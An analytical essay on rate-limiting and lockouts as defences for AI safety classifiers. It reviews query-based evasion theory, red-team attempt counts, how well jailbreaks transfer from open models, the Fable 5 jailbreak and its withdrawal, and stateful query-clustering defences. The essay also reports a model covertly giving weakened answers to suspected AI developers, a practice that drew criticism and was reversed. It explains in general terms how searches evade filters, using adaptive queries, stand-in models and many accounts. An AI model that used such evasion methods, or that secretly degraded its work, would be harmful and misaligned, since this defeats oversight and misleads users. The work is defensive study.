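Computer scientists studied this problem with spam filters long before anyone used classifiers to protect language models. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) imagined a spammer with an ideal message that the filter flags. The spammer can submit messages to see whether the filter flags them, and wants to find one that passes and is as close as possible to the ideal one.

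They mainly studied linear classifiers. A linear classifier gives each feature of a message, such as the presence of a word, a positive or negative weight. It adds up the weights and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Many spam filters worked this way.

Lowd and Meek proved that when features can take any numerical value, the spammer can get as close as they like to the passing message that requires the least change from the original. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features, so doubling the features multiplies the queries by roughly a fixed factor, whereas under exponential growth it could square them. When features are either present or absent and every change counts equally, the spammer can find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, again using polynomially many queries.

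The spammer can find a message that passes without understanding the whole filter, which would be much harder. In the present-or-absent case, even working out whether a particular word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so computer scientists expect it to be impractical for large filters in the worst case.

But Lowd and Meek also describe a classifier that queries hardly help a spammer to evade. It lets only two messages through, and the spammer already knows the worse one. To find the other, the spammer needs a "lucky guess" or an exponentially long search. This is very close to HOTP, where one wrong code gives no hint of the right one. A yes-or-no answer is therefore dangerous only when similar inputs tend to get similar verdicts. A useful safety classifier can't avoid that, because it has to recognise harmful requests it has never seen before.

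In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues extended the result to a much larger family of classifiers. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into a flagged region and an unflagged one. Their result applies when one of these regions is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in it never leaves it. They proved that, when the total change to an input is measured by adding up the size of each change, polynomially many queries are enough to find an input that passes with nearly the smallest possible total change. The searcher doesn't need to map the whole boundary between the regions, which can take exponentially many queries.

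The search is this efficient partly because a well-chosen query can halve the searcher's uncertainty. If the searcher knows the size of the required change to within 1,000 units, ten such queries narrow it to about one unit. Guessing at random among 1,000 possibilities would take about 500 attempts on average.

Both results rest on strong assumptions. The classifier stays fixed and always gives the same verdict on the same input. The searcher knows which features the classifier uses, can submit any combination of them, has no limit on queries, and starts with one flagged example and one unflagged one. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their queries would make the searcher's intentions easier to infer, and that many real attackers would need to avoid this, but they set the problem aside because they want to study the worst case.

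A modern safety classifier violates several of these assumptions. It is a large neural network, so it is not linear, and neither of its regions is likely to be convex. Outsiders don't know its features, and a change to a sentence can alter many of them at once. We therefore can't use the theorems to work out how many queries a search against such a classifier takes.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014) proved a more general result in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*: if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from examples, an attacker who sees enough of its verdicts can efficiently learn to imitate it. Their argument is that the attacker has the same kind of learning problem as the defender, but an easier one, because some classifier in the defender's own family is certain to match the verdicts perfectly.

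The theorem doesn't settle the matter for language models either, because it requires a formal guarantee that learning will succeed, and developers train large networks without one. It also concerns accuracy on typical inputs, whereas a searcher needs an unusual input that the classifier gets wrong. Still, it suggests that making a classifier more accurate won't by itself make its verdicts less informative.

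Practical evidence also supports this. AISI reports that random search failed entirely, even against basic classifiers, while its adaptive search succeeded against the strongest deployed ones.

### Why 198,000 failed attempts don't give a safe limit

The operator of a HOTP server can decide what risk to accept and calculate the limit on attempts from that. To do the same for a filter, its operator would need to know the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The obvious way to estimate that chance is to have people attack the filter and count how many attempts succeed.

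Cunningham and colleagues ran such tests on four successive designs. Testers had to find one strategy that got detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A strategy that worked on more than five counted as a high-risk vulnerability, and one that worked on all eight counted as universal.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the test |
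|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The final system, Constitutional Classifiers++, withstood about 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the probability of no successes would be (1 − *p*)^198,000, which is 5% when *p* is about 1.5 in 100,000. That value is therefore the upper 95% confidence limit for *p*.

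If attempts were independent, an operator could use this number to treat the filter almost like a HOTP server. Six attempts would carry a risk of at most about 1 in 11,000, and 100 attempts at most 0.15%. But people's attempts aren't independent, because they look at what failed and try something better.

The bound can badly understate a searcher's chance of success, as an invented example shows. Suppose a jailbreak takes 20 successive improvements, and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the next one. If 100 testers make 1,980 attempts each, they will average about two improvements and none will get anywhere near 20, so the test will record 198,000 failures. But a single searcher has a slightly better than even chance of finishing within 20,000 attempts, and is almost certain to finish within 40,000. Under the bound, those chances would be at most 26% and 45%.

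For a very short search, the bound instead overstates the chance of success. It allows a 0.015% chance within ten attempts, when the true chance in this example is zero. A strict lockout may not keep the search that short, however, because a searcher who loses an account keeps every improvement and can continue from there on the next one.

Attempts by the same tester are also likely to resemble each other. If the 198,000 attempts were variations on 1,000 ideas, it would make more sense to count 1,000 failures, and the bound would be about 3 in 1,000 per idea. We don't know how many separate ideas there were.

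The two-stage system, the intermediate design mentioned earlier, withstood 569,000 attempts, which by the same reasoning would put the chance of success per attempt below about 1 in 190,000. Yet outside experts found universal jailbreaks for it. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many attempts this took, so we can't say that the experts' success rate exceeded the bound. But one group's failures clearly didn't establish what another group, with different skills and automated tools, could do.

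Even the comparison between the designs is less certain than it looks, because the final system's rate of high-risk vulnerabilities is based on a single discovery. That rate was the lowest, at about 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for the two-stage system. If the final system were as vulnerable as the two-stage one, a test of 198,000 attempts would find one vulnerability or none about 48% of the time. If it were as vulnerable as the oldest design, the probability would be 12%. The final system may well be better, and finding its one vulnerability took 30 hours, but counting successes this rare can't show that convincingly.

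So an operator can't calculate a safe limit for a filter as M'Raihi and colleagues did for a code. The best substitute is probably to run strong searches against the filter, count the flags they draw, and set the limit well below that number. This limit would be an informed guess, and a better search program could make it obsolete.

### Giving away less than a full verdict

A provider could try to reveal less with each verdict. Companies often reveal more than a plain yes or no. Anthropic returns a category with each refusal, and OpenAI can return an error named "cyber_policy". Four possible categories plus "not flagged" make five outcomes, so each answer would provide 2.3 bits if all were equally likely.

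Removing the category would be easy, but it helps honest users. A biologist who knows that the biology filter blocked a request can apply for trusted access or rephrase the question. OpenAI advises people with permitted requests to try again with a narrower scope and only the context needed. It also warns that changing the wording doesn't make a forbidden request permissible. This is sensible advice, but honest users can follow it only if they know that the first request failed, and the searcher needs the same information.

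### Delaying the verdict

A delayed verdict carries the same information, but the delay slows down a search that needs one verdict before it can choose the next query. If 660,000 queries had to go one after another, a ten-second wait for each would add 76 days.

A real search could probably send many queries at once. Suppose it sends them in 1,000 batches and needs each batch's results to prepare the next. A ten-second delay per batch would add less than three hours, and an hour's delay per batch would add 42 days. Unlike HOTP's growing delay, this wait doesn't shrink when the searcher opens more accounts, because every account has to wait for the same results.

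Delaying answers makes honest users wait too. The provider would have to delay all answers by the same amount, because if it delayed only refusals, the searcher could treat a missing answer as a sign of refusal. A ten-second delay per answer would add more than three minutes to a session of 20 requests, and an hour per answer would make the product useless.

In practice, companies use delays for a different purpose. OpenAI's extra checks, for example, hold back an answer only until they finish. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a guide to a set of safety tools for developers, describes the choice more generally. An application can wait until every check has finished, which is safer but slower, or show the answer as the model writes it, which risks displaying something harmful. Waiting is the default, and it also avoids showing the searcher where in an answer the filter stopped it.

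A delay that applies only to suspicious requests can make a search easier. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, analysed classifiers that can abstain, or give no verdict, on some inputs. Abstaining on inputs close to the classifier's boundary is the best policy against someone who already knows the classifier and wants to get just past that boundary, but the worst against someone still trying to learn where it is, because each abstention reveals that the boundary is nearby.

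A visible extra check works somewhat like an abstention, because the user can infer that the first stage flagged the request, even if the second stage then allows it. The searcher therefore sees three outcomes (a quick answer, a delayed answer and a refusal), which can provide up to 1.58 bits instead of one. A provider could hide the difference by making all answers equally slow. But in the final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, only about 5.5% of traffic went to the second stage, so this would delay roughly 17 honest requests for every one that needed the check.

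### Hiding the verdict

Anthropic tried a stronger approach when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. When one safeguard detected that someone was developing advanced AI models, for example by building the infrastructure to train them, it didn't notify them or switch to another model. Fable 5 still answered, but less effectively than it could have. Anthropic did this by modifying the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, according to the original wording, which Willison (2026) preserved in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation remained visible.

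Anthropic's explanation was about what a searcher can learn. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes the company as writing, "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Making them robust takes time. A hidden safeguard could target a narrower range of requests, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives.

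This argument has some merit. A searcher who sees a refusal knows immediately to try something else, so the developer needs a wide safety margin. If the searcher can't find the boundary, the margin can be narrower, and fewer honest people get blocked.

But hiding a verdict only makes it harder to read. Suppose a searcher can tell a weakened answer from a full one 90% of the time. A verdict that is equally likely to go either way then provides 0.53 bits of information instead of one, so the search needs about twice as many queries. If the searcher is right only 75% of the time, it needs about five times as many. Even the longer search would cost under $2,000 at the prices AISI paid for its search against Anthropic's classifiers. Hiding would work better in subjects where the searcher can't judge the quality of an answer than in those where they can check it by running code.

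Honest users have the same difficulty, and much less reason to suspect that anything is wrong. After a visible refusal, they can use another model, complain or apply for an exemption. If they receive a deliberately weakened answer instead, they may build on it. They also won't report the mistake, so the developer loses one way to discover false positives.

Criticism began within hours of the launch. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that it came from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic as well as from open-source researchers. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the covert loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

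Some critics objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was reserving its best model for its own frontier research, and that this would increase the imbalance of power. Making refusals visible wouldn't address that objection. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

Anthropic reversed the policy. It apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and announced that flagged requests would visibly switch to Claude Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. The system card's changelog records the new behaviour on 11 June, two days after the launch.

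The change also had a drawback for honest users. According to Goldman, an Anthropic spokesperson warned that people might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Users got a safeguard they could see and contest, but it might interrupt them more often. That seems the better choice for a general product, because a company that secretly weakens some answers gives customers a reason to doubt all of them, including the great majority it hasn't changed.

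### Choosing a classifier at random

The provider could also keep its verdicts visible but make them less predictable, for example by running several classifiers and choosing one at random for each request. Vorobeychik and Li calculated how much this helps with two classifiers. If they disagree on a share Δ of inputs, and the provider uses the first with probability *p*, an attacker who imitates the mixture with a single classifier will be wrong on a share of

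Δ × min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

no matter how many verdicts they collect. If the two disagree on 2% of requests and the provider chooses between them equally often, the attacker's imitation will be wrong on 1%.

The protection depends entirely on disagreement between the classifiers, and good classifiers rarely disagree. If each is wrong on at most 1% of requests, they can't disagree on more than 2%. Vorobeychik and Li found this in experiments with spam filters trained on emails from the energy company Enron. Random selection made imitation much less accurate when the filters had little training data, but the advantage faded as the filters improved. In most of the cases they analysed, the defender does best either to pick between the two classifiers with equal probability or always to use the better one. Equal probability suits highly targeted attacks, while always using the better classifier is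 usually best against indiscriminate ones.

The designs of Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the drawbacks of choosing a classifier at random. Choosing with equal odds between the final system, which flags 0.050% of traffic, and the oldest one, which flags 0.073%, would flag about 0.062%, so users would see nearly a quarter more refusals than with the final system alone. It would also be less safe, because a jailbreak that got past only the older system would work on half of all attempts, and at least once in five attempts 97% of the time. If the provider runs two classifiers anyway, it would be safer to block a request when either one flags it, though this would raise false positives further.

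Random verdicts are also weaker if the provider makes a new random choice for every query, because a searcher can then send the same input several times and combine the answers. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting image classifiers, estimates that an attacker who knows about its randomised defence needs only about five times as many queries to get around it.

*ADS-C* (2026), which protects classifiers against copying, avoids this by tying each altered answer to the input, so repeating a query always gives the same result. An honest user who gets an unlucky result then can't get a different one by trying the same request again.

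Adding random errors works even less well. *Model Privacy* (2025) analyses a defender that randomly flips some of its verdicts, and shows that an attacker learns nothing from them if they are completely random, but they are then useless to everyone else too. A safety filter couldn't let harmful requests through at random, but it could block some harmless ones. If it blocked one in ten unflagged requests, a verdict that was equally likely to go either way before the errors were added would still provide 0.76 bits. Even if it blocked half of them, the verdict would provide 0.31 bits, and the searcher would need only about three times as many queries as without the errors.

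A more promising variant would permanently assign each account to one classifier. Repeating a query would then reveal nothing new, and an input that passed on one account might fail on another. This would make the filter more like HOTP, which uses a separate key for every token. But accounts would be separated only to the extent that their classifiers disagreed, and a searcher with enough accounts could still study all the classifiers. The provider would also have to maintain several equally good classifiers, and two colleagues who sent the same harmless request could get different results without knowing why.

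## Where else can the search be run, and how long does a success last?

Every guess at a HOTP code has to go through the server that keeps the count, unless the attacker can find the key. An attacker who had recorded seven old codes could test possible keys on their own computer, since a wrong key would almost never reproduce all seven. But at a trillion keys per second, trying every 128-bit key would take about ten billion billion years.

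### Online and offline guessing

Security engineers call guessing "online" when every attempt has to go through the server, and "offline" when the attacker has something that lets them check guesses without contacting it. A limit on attempts has no effect on offline guessing.

Theft can move passwords from the first situation to the second. A password of eight random lower-case letters has about 209 billion possibilities. Under NIST's maximum of 100 failures, an attacker's chance of guessing it at the login page is about 1 in 2 billion. If the attacker steals the file of scrambled passwords and can test a billion guesses per second, they can try every possibility in three and a half minutes. The login page still has its limit, but the attacker doesn't use the page until they know the password. With a slower scrambling method that allows only ten guesses per second, the same search would take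 660 years, although the attacker can shorten it by adding computers.

Someone who stole an AI company's safety classifier could, like the thief with the password file, test inputs privately and get the same verdicts the real filter would give. Without the classifier, a searcher can still practise on a stand-in, another filter or model that they run themselves, where no provider counts their attempts or bans them. But the stand-in's verdicts may not hold for the real system, so the searcher has to try an input there to find out whether it works.

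Stand-ins are easy to get because many AI models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained model for anyone to download. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that each new release adds to the models an attacker can practise on.

Some safety classifiers are open-weight too, including Llama Guard 3 Vision, which checks images as well as text. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) assumed full access to classifiers of this type and made them reject harmless images, with a success rate of 84% across four classifiers. These were false alarms, not jailbreaks, but they matter for a limit on flags because a user who innocently uploaded such an image could get a flag.

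### How often a success carries over

An attack "transfers" if it was developed on one system and also works on another. The most relevant measurement for safety filters is in *STACK* (2025), for which McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues built a set of filters from open models and attacked it. They succeeded 71% of the time when they could send queries to the target, and 33% of the time when they prepared the attack without any access to it. The attack therefore kept nearly half its success rate without any practice queries that the target's operator could have counted. This was a research system, though, and a company's own filters may differ more from anything the public can download.

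Other studies measure transfer between the main models, without separate filters, and often find much less of it. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, built a collection of attacks for each of four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models, then tried each collection on the other three. Between 12.3% and 33.7% of the attacks produced a harmful answer from the model they were built for, but only 1.4% to 7.9% did so on another generation. The Gemma 3 collection had the highest success rate on its own model, but only 2.4% of its attacks worked on Gemma 4.

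The measured transfer rate depends on what counts as a success. An earlier version of Mitra's paper counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, which made transfer look 6 to 16 times more common. Many of the replayed attacks stopped the model from refusing but didn't get anything harmful out of it.

The model an attacker practises on also matters. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, studied a different kind of attack, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. They took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in a public competition and replayed them on 15 models. The success rate ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.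 None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus 4.5.

If safety filters behave in the same way, practising on a weak public filter is poor preparation for attacking a strong private one. But a jailbreak that beats the strongest filter could work against several companies' filters.

Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, also found little transfer. People had tried to trick an AI payment agent into sending money to someone it wasn't allowed to pay, and Uchibeke replayed 2,809 of their attempts on 14 models. Only 73 worked on any model, and only one worked on as many as five. Many of the attempts had probably failed the first time too, so the 73 say little about how often a successful attack transfers. But even among those 73, hardly any worked widely. (Uchibeke's company develops a security check for such payments, so it has an interest in how these results look.)

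A searcher who prepares inputs elsewhere and tries only the finished ones on the real filter needs far fewer attempts there. The protection that a limit on attempts still gives depends on the transfer rate, which is the chance that a prepared input also works on the real filter. The table gives the chance that at least one of ten prepared inputs works, assuming that each has the same chance and that the outcomes are independent.

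| Share of prepared inputs that transfer | Average number of tries until one works | Chance that at least one of ten works |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (lowest rate between Gemma generations) | 71 | 13% |
| 7.9% (highest rate between Gemma generations) | 13 | 56% |
| 33% (McKenzie and colleagues' filters) | 3 | 98% |

Ten guesses at a six-digit code with a window of one have a 0.001% chance of success, so even the lowest rate in the table is a serious problem for a filter that locks accounts after 10 flags. The real chances are probably lower than those in the table, because inputs prepared on the same stand-in will tend to fail together. The systems in these studies were also easier targets than the strongest commercial filters.

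A provider can try to make attacks less likely to transfer from another model. Wertheizer and colleagues gave models a short extra round of training to make their internal handling of harmful requests less like another model's. On the open-weight model Mistral-7B, this cut the success rate of transferred attacks from 36% to about 1%. The training needed only 30 harmful prompts and took at most half an hour on one graphics processor. It also raised the model's refusal rate on a set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests by about 4 percentage points.

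The training gave less protection against people who could attack the modified model directly. Its main benefit is forcing searchers back to the real system, where the provider can count attempts. It would therefore complement a lockout, if it also works on large commercial models. Wertheizer and colleagues tested only models that are small and old by today's standards, with at most 14 billion parameters.

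### The same model in several clouds

When several companies sell the same model with the same classifiers, an input that passes the filters on one company's platform should almost always pass on the others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as places to get Fable 5, in addition to Anthropic's own products.

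This is still online guessing, because every request goes through a company that could count it. But if the four companies keep separate counts, a limit of 20 flags becomes 80 for someone with one account on each. That is a small gain for a searcher who already has thousands of accounts. The bigger problem is that each company may see only a quarter of the search, which makes it harder to recognise.

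### What a success is worth

A guessed HOTP code works only once, so an attacker who has used it can't sell it and has to start guessing again to get back in.

A universal jailbreak keeps working until someone fixes the filter, and the person who found it can give it to other people, who then don't have to search. They may never trigger a flag, in which case a limit on flags won't stop them.

Sharing also reduces what each person pays for the search. The earlier estimate for a search against a lockout after 10 flags, with accounts at a dollar each, was $33,000. That is a lot for one person, but a thousand people splitting it would pay $33 each.

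People have shared jailbreaks openly. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) drew on JailbreakChat, a website that collected universal jailbreaks from early 2023 to 2024. Users uploaded jailbreaks and others voted on whether they worked, so a newcomer could start with the most popular one. CNAS recommends that governments assessing a jailbreak consider its "diffusion", meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce it.

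But publishing a jailbreak also shortens the time it works, since the provider can visit the same websites. Someone who wants a jailbreak to last has a reason to keep it private, but then fewer people benefit from the search.

### Retraining as a substitute for the counter

Retraining the classifier after someone discovers a jailbreak is the nearest equivalent of HOTP's moving counter. Both make an old success useless, but retraining is slower and less reliable.

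When an HOTP server accepts a code, it advances the counter, which immediately cancels that code. When a jailbreak succeeds, the classifier has judged the request harmless, so there is no flag to prompt a fix. The jailbreak keeps working until the provider learns about it in some other way, for example from a later review of stored conversations or a researcher's report.

The next HOTP code is also unrelated to the last one, so an attacker can't adapt an old guess. A retrained classifier still resembles the previous version, so a small change to the old jailbreak may get past it. Retraining can also cause new false positives, whereas advancing the counter doesn't inconvenience honest users.

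### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Such a fix can become complicated. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch on 9 June 2026, but Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak.

A separate report by researchers at Amazon had far greater consequences. They had bypassed the safeguards and used Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of them, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it.

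On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. CNAS says this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model, and that the government acted after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

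For users, the result was the same as if Anthropic had kept one count of flags for the whole filter and locked it. The withdrawal stopped anyone from using the jailbreak on Fable 5, but it also stopped every honest customer from using the model.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the jailbreak justified the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the day the order arrived, Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It added that thousands of hours of testing before the launch, including by the US government and AISI, had not produced a universal one. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading company could release a new one.

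Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't already get elsewhere.

The government took the report more seriously. CNAS quotes the administration as saying the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". The jailbreak's severity was still in dispute when CNAS published its analysis on 26 June. Much of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor.

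Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

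The 99% figure is for one known technique, so we can't infer from it how well the classifier handles a modified version. If each repeat of the known technique had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 69 times would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. A lockout after 10 flags would reduce that chance to about 10%. A limit on attempts therefore works well with a good fix, because people who keep trying the old jailbreak now collect flags.

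The government may have lifted the controls because the new classifier fixed a serious jailbreak, or because officials came to accept that the jailbreak had been minor, so the decision doesn't settle the argument about severity. GovConWire, citing CNN, reports only that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the controls were lifted after coordination with Anthropic and others in government.

To make such disputes easier to resolve, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can obtain it. A public jailbreak gets the maximum score on the last factor, while one that a trusted researcher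 keeps confidential gets zero.

A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do is level 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw. Every security scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would be level 0 today.

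Under this rule, Anthropic's finding that other models could do the same work would probably have decided the Fable 5 case. CNAS would also consider whether the capability is already available, but it recommends that government agencies reproduce and assess the jailbreak themselves. That seems wise, since a developer has a reason to choose comparisons that make jailbreaks of its own models look harmless.

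### How fast a filter can change

Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, but that time included negotiations with the government as well as work on the classifier. Research suggests that retraining the classifier can be much faster.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) aimed to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. They took one successful example of each of six known strategies and had a language model write up to 1,000 similar ones. They then trained an input classifier on these and on ordinary harmless requests. On average across three models, this cut the success rate of the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and of new variants by more than 15.

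Most of the improvement came from the extra examples. When the same classifier was trained only on the original jailbreaks, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, counting both familiar strategies and variants. With the full set of generated examples, about 1.3% did, and refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

The fix reduced the success of the strategies it was based on by about 99.6%, but the success of variants by 93.6%. Someone who modifies an old jailbreak is therefore more likely to succeed than someone who repeats it, whereas with HOTP's counter, an old code gives no advantage.

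Peng and colleagues also warn that a fast fix may not be enough if a single answer can cause great harm. A fast fix works better when an attacker needs the model's help for a long time. Even then, a fix that takes a day can come too late, because at one exchange per minute, a project that needs 100 exchanges takes less than two hours.

Piet and colleagues tested how well a jailbreak detector works when nobody updates it. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023 and trained the detector on the first month. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own verdicts, without new human labels, cut the share it missed from 4% to 0.3%, with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

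This worked because jailbreaks changed gradually. Each week the detector could still recognise most of the new ones, and training on them prepared it for the next small change. The method would work less well against a completely new technique, which the detector would label as harmless and then learn to let through. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers weren't adapting to the detector, but an automated search does adapt to it.

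Later systems are designed to automate more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) looks for requests unlike those it was trained on, and needed a median of two training updates to reach its best performance against a new wave of attacks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) regularly searches for newly published jailbreak collections and research papers, and adds them to its records without human help. That could considerably shorten the time a public jailbreak keeps working, but it wouldn't find one that its discoverer kept secret.

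Some evidence now also comes from a commercial product. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system at the Chinese security company Sangfor that retrains its safety classifier against a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. The old manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

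Staff still have to confirm each threat before retraining starts, and for a new jailbreak technique they first collect at least 30 examples. The 16 to 24 hours therefore probably don't include the time a jailbreak is in use before anyone notices it, which for a private jailbreak could be most of the time it works.

Fast retraining also makes a limit on attempts more useful, because the classifier can change before the slowed search finishes. With 100 accounts and HOTP's growing delay, the search against Anthropic's classifiers would take about 315 days. A provider that retrained every week would change the classifier 45 times during the search, and inputs that had passed early on might no longer pass. With 1,000 accounts, the same search would take about three days of waiting and could finish before the first change. Even after an update, much of what the searcher had learned about the old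 classifier might still be true of the new one.

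## Can attempts be counted by how alike they are?

An automated search sends thousands of inputs that differ only slightly from one another, to find which changes help. A searcher who opens a new account starts with no recorded attempts, but the new inputs still resemble the earlier ones. A provider that recognises the resemblance can count them together, whichever accounts they come from.

A stateful defence evaluates each request in light of earlier ones. The idea predates today's AI filters and has a discouraging history.

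### The idea began with image classifiers

A small change to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it. Someone looking for such a change sends the classifier a series of nearly identical pictures. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed watching for that pattern instead of checking each picture for tampering, which had proved very difficult.

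Chen and colleagues' system turned each picture into 256 numbers, giving similar numbers to pictures that look alike. It kept a history for each account and compared every new picture with the 50 most similar ones in that history. If the average distance to those 50 was too small, it cancelled the account. They set the threshold so that a random stream of ordinary pictures would trigger it 0.1% of the time.

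Chen and colleagues measured an attack by the number of accounts it would use up. Two existing searches still succeeded every time, but one set off 288 detections and the other 6,377. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, which is as early as possible for a system that needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison, so the defence was in effect a lockout after 51 similar queries. The most effective adapted search they found would still have used up 97 accounts to get one picture mislabelled.

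The distillers who had 24,000 accounts could easily have used 97 of them. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that attackers can open accounts freely, so its system keeps one store of fingerprints for all users. To make a fingerprint, the system cuts a picture into overlapping segments, runs each segment through a one-way hash function, and keeps 50 of the results. If more than 25 of them match any one earlier picture's fingerprint, the system rejects the new picture but leaves the account open, so an honest user who triggers it by mistake loses only one answer.

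In its developers' tests, Blacklight usually detected a search within seven queries, and no search succeeded within 100,000 queries. The system empties its store once a day. Li and colleagues calculated that someone who stopped at every rejection and waited until the next day would need about three years, even with the fastest search. Unlike HOTP's delay, this daily wait doesn't grow with each failure, but opening more accounts doesn't shorten it.

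But when Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested four such defences, including both of these, in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, searches adapted to the defences succeeded almost 100% of the time. Feng and colleagues attribute the weakness to the defences' own responses, since every rejection or ban reveals something about how alike attempts can be before the system reacts.

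Chen and colleagues had considered this leak. They calculated that cancelling an account would reveal at most about 5.6 bits, and expected that a searcher would need thousands of accounts to learn enough. A system that rejects the query but leaves the account open reveals less each time, but the searcher can then try again from the same account. This is gentler on honest users, and it also makes the defence easier to study.

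The definition of "alike" is also a compromise, because a looser one catches more searches but flags more honest users. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on the detection rates that such defences can reach.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes an image defence that Feng's adapted search beat only by adding a large amount of noise to the picture. That restricts an attacker whose picture must still look like the original. Language is more flexible, since two requests can ask for the same thing with hardly a word in common.

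### How the system groups requests

A defence for text therefore has to compare meanings. It also can't treat similarity as proof of an attack, because thousands of students may ask nearly the same homework question in one week.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, dealt with both problems by grouping requests by meaning and having a language model read the suspicious groups. They designed their monitor to catch attackers who split a cyberattack into harmless-looking tasks and spread them over many accounts. In November 2026, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested a version of it against automated searches for jailbreaks. It works as follows:

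1. A query classifier reads the new request by itself and decides whether to block it, as an ordinary filter would.
2. Whatever the verdict, an embedding model converts the request into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Requests with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. The system compares this vector with the centre of every existing group, or cluster. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. If the nearest centre scores at least 0.6, the request joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise it starts a new cluster.
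4. When a cluster has five different members, a second language model reads them together and decides whether they amount to an attack. Exact repeats don't count as new members.
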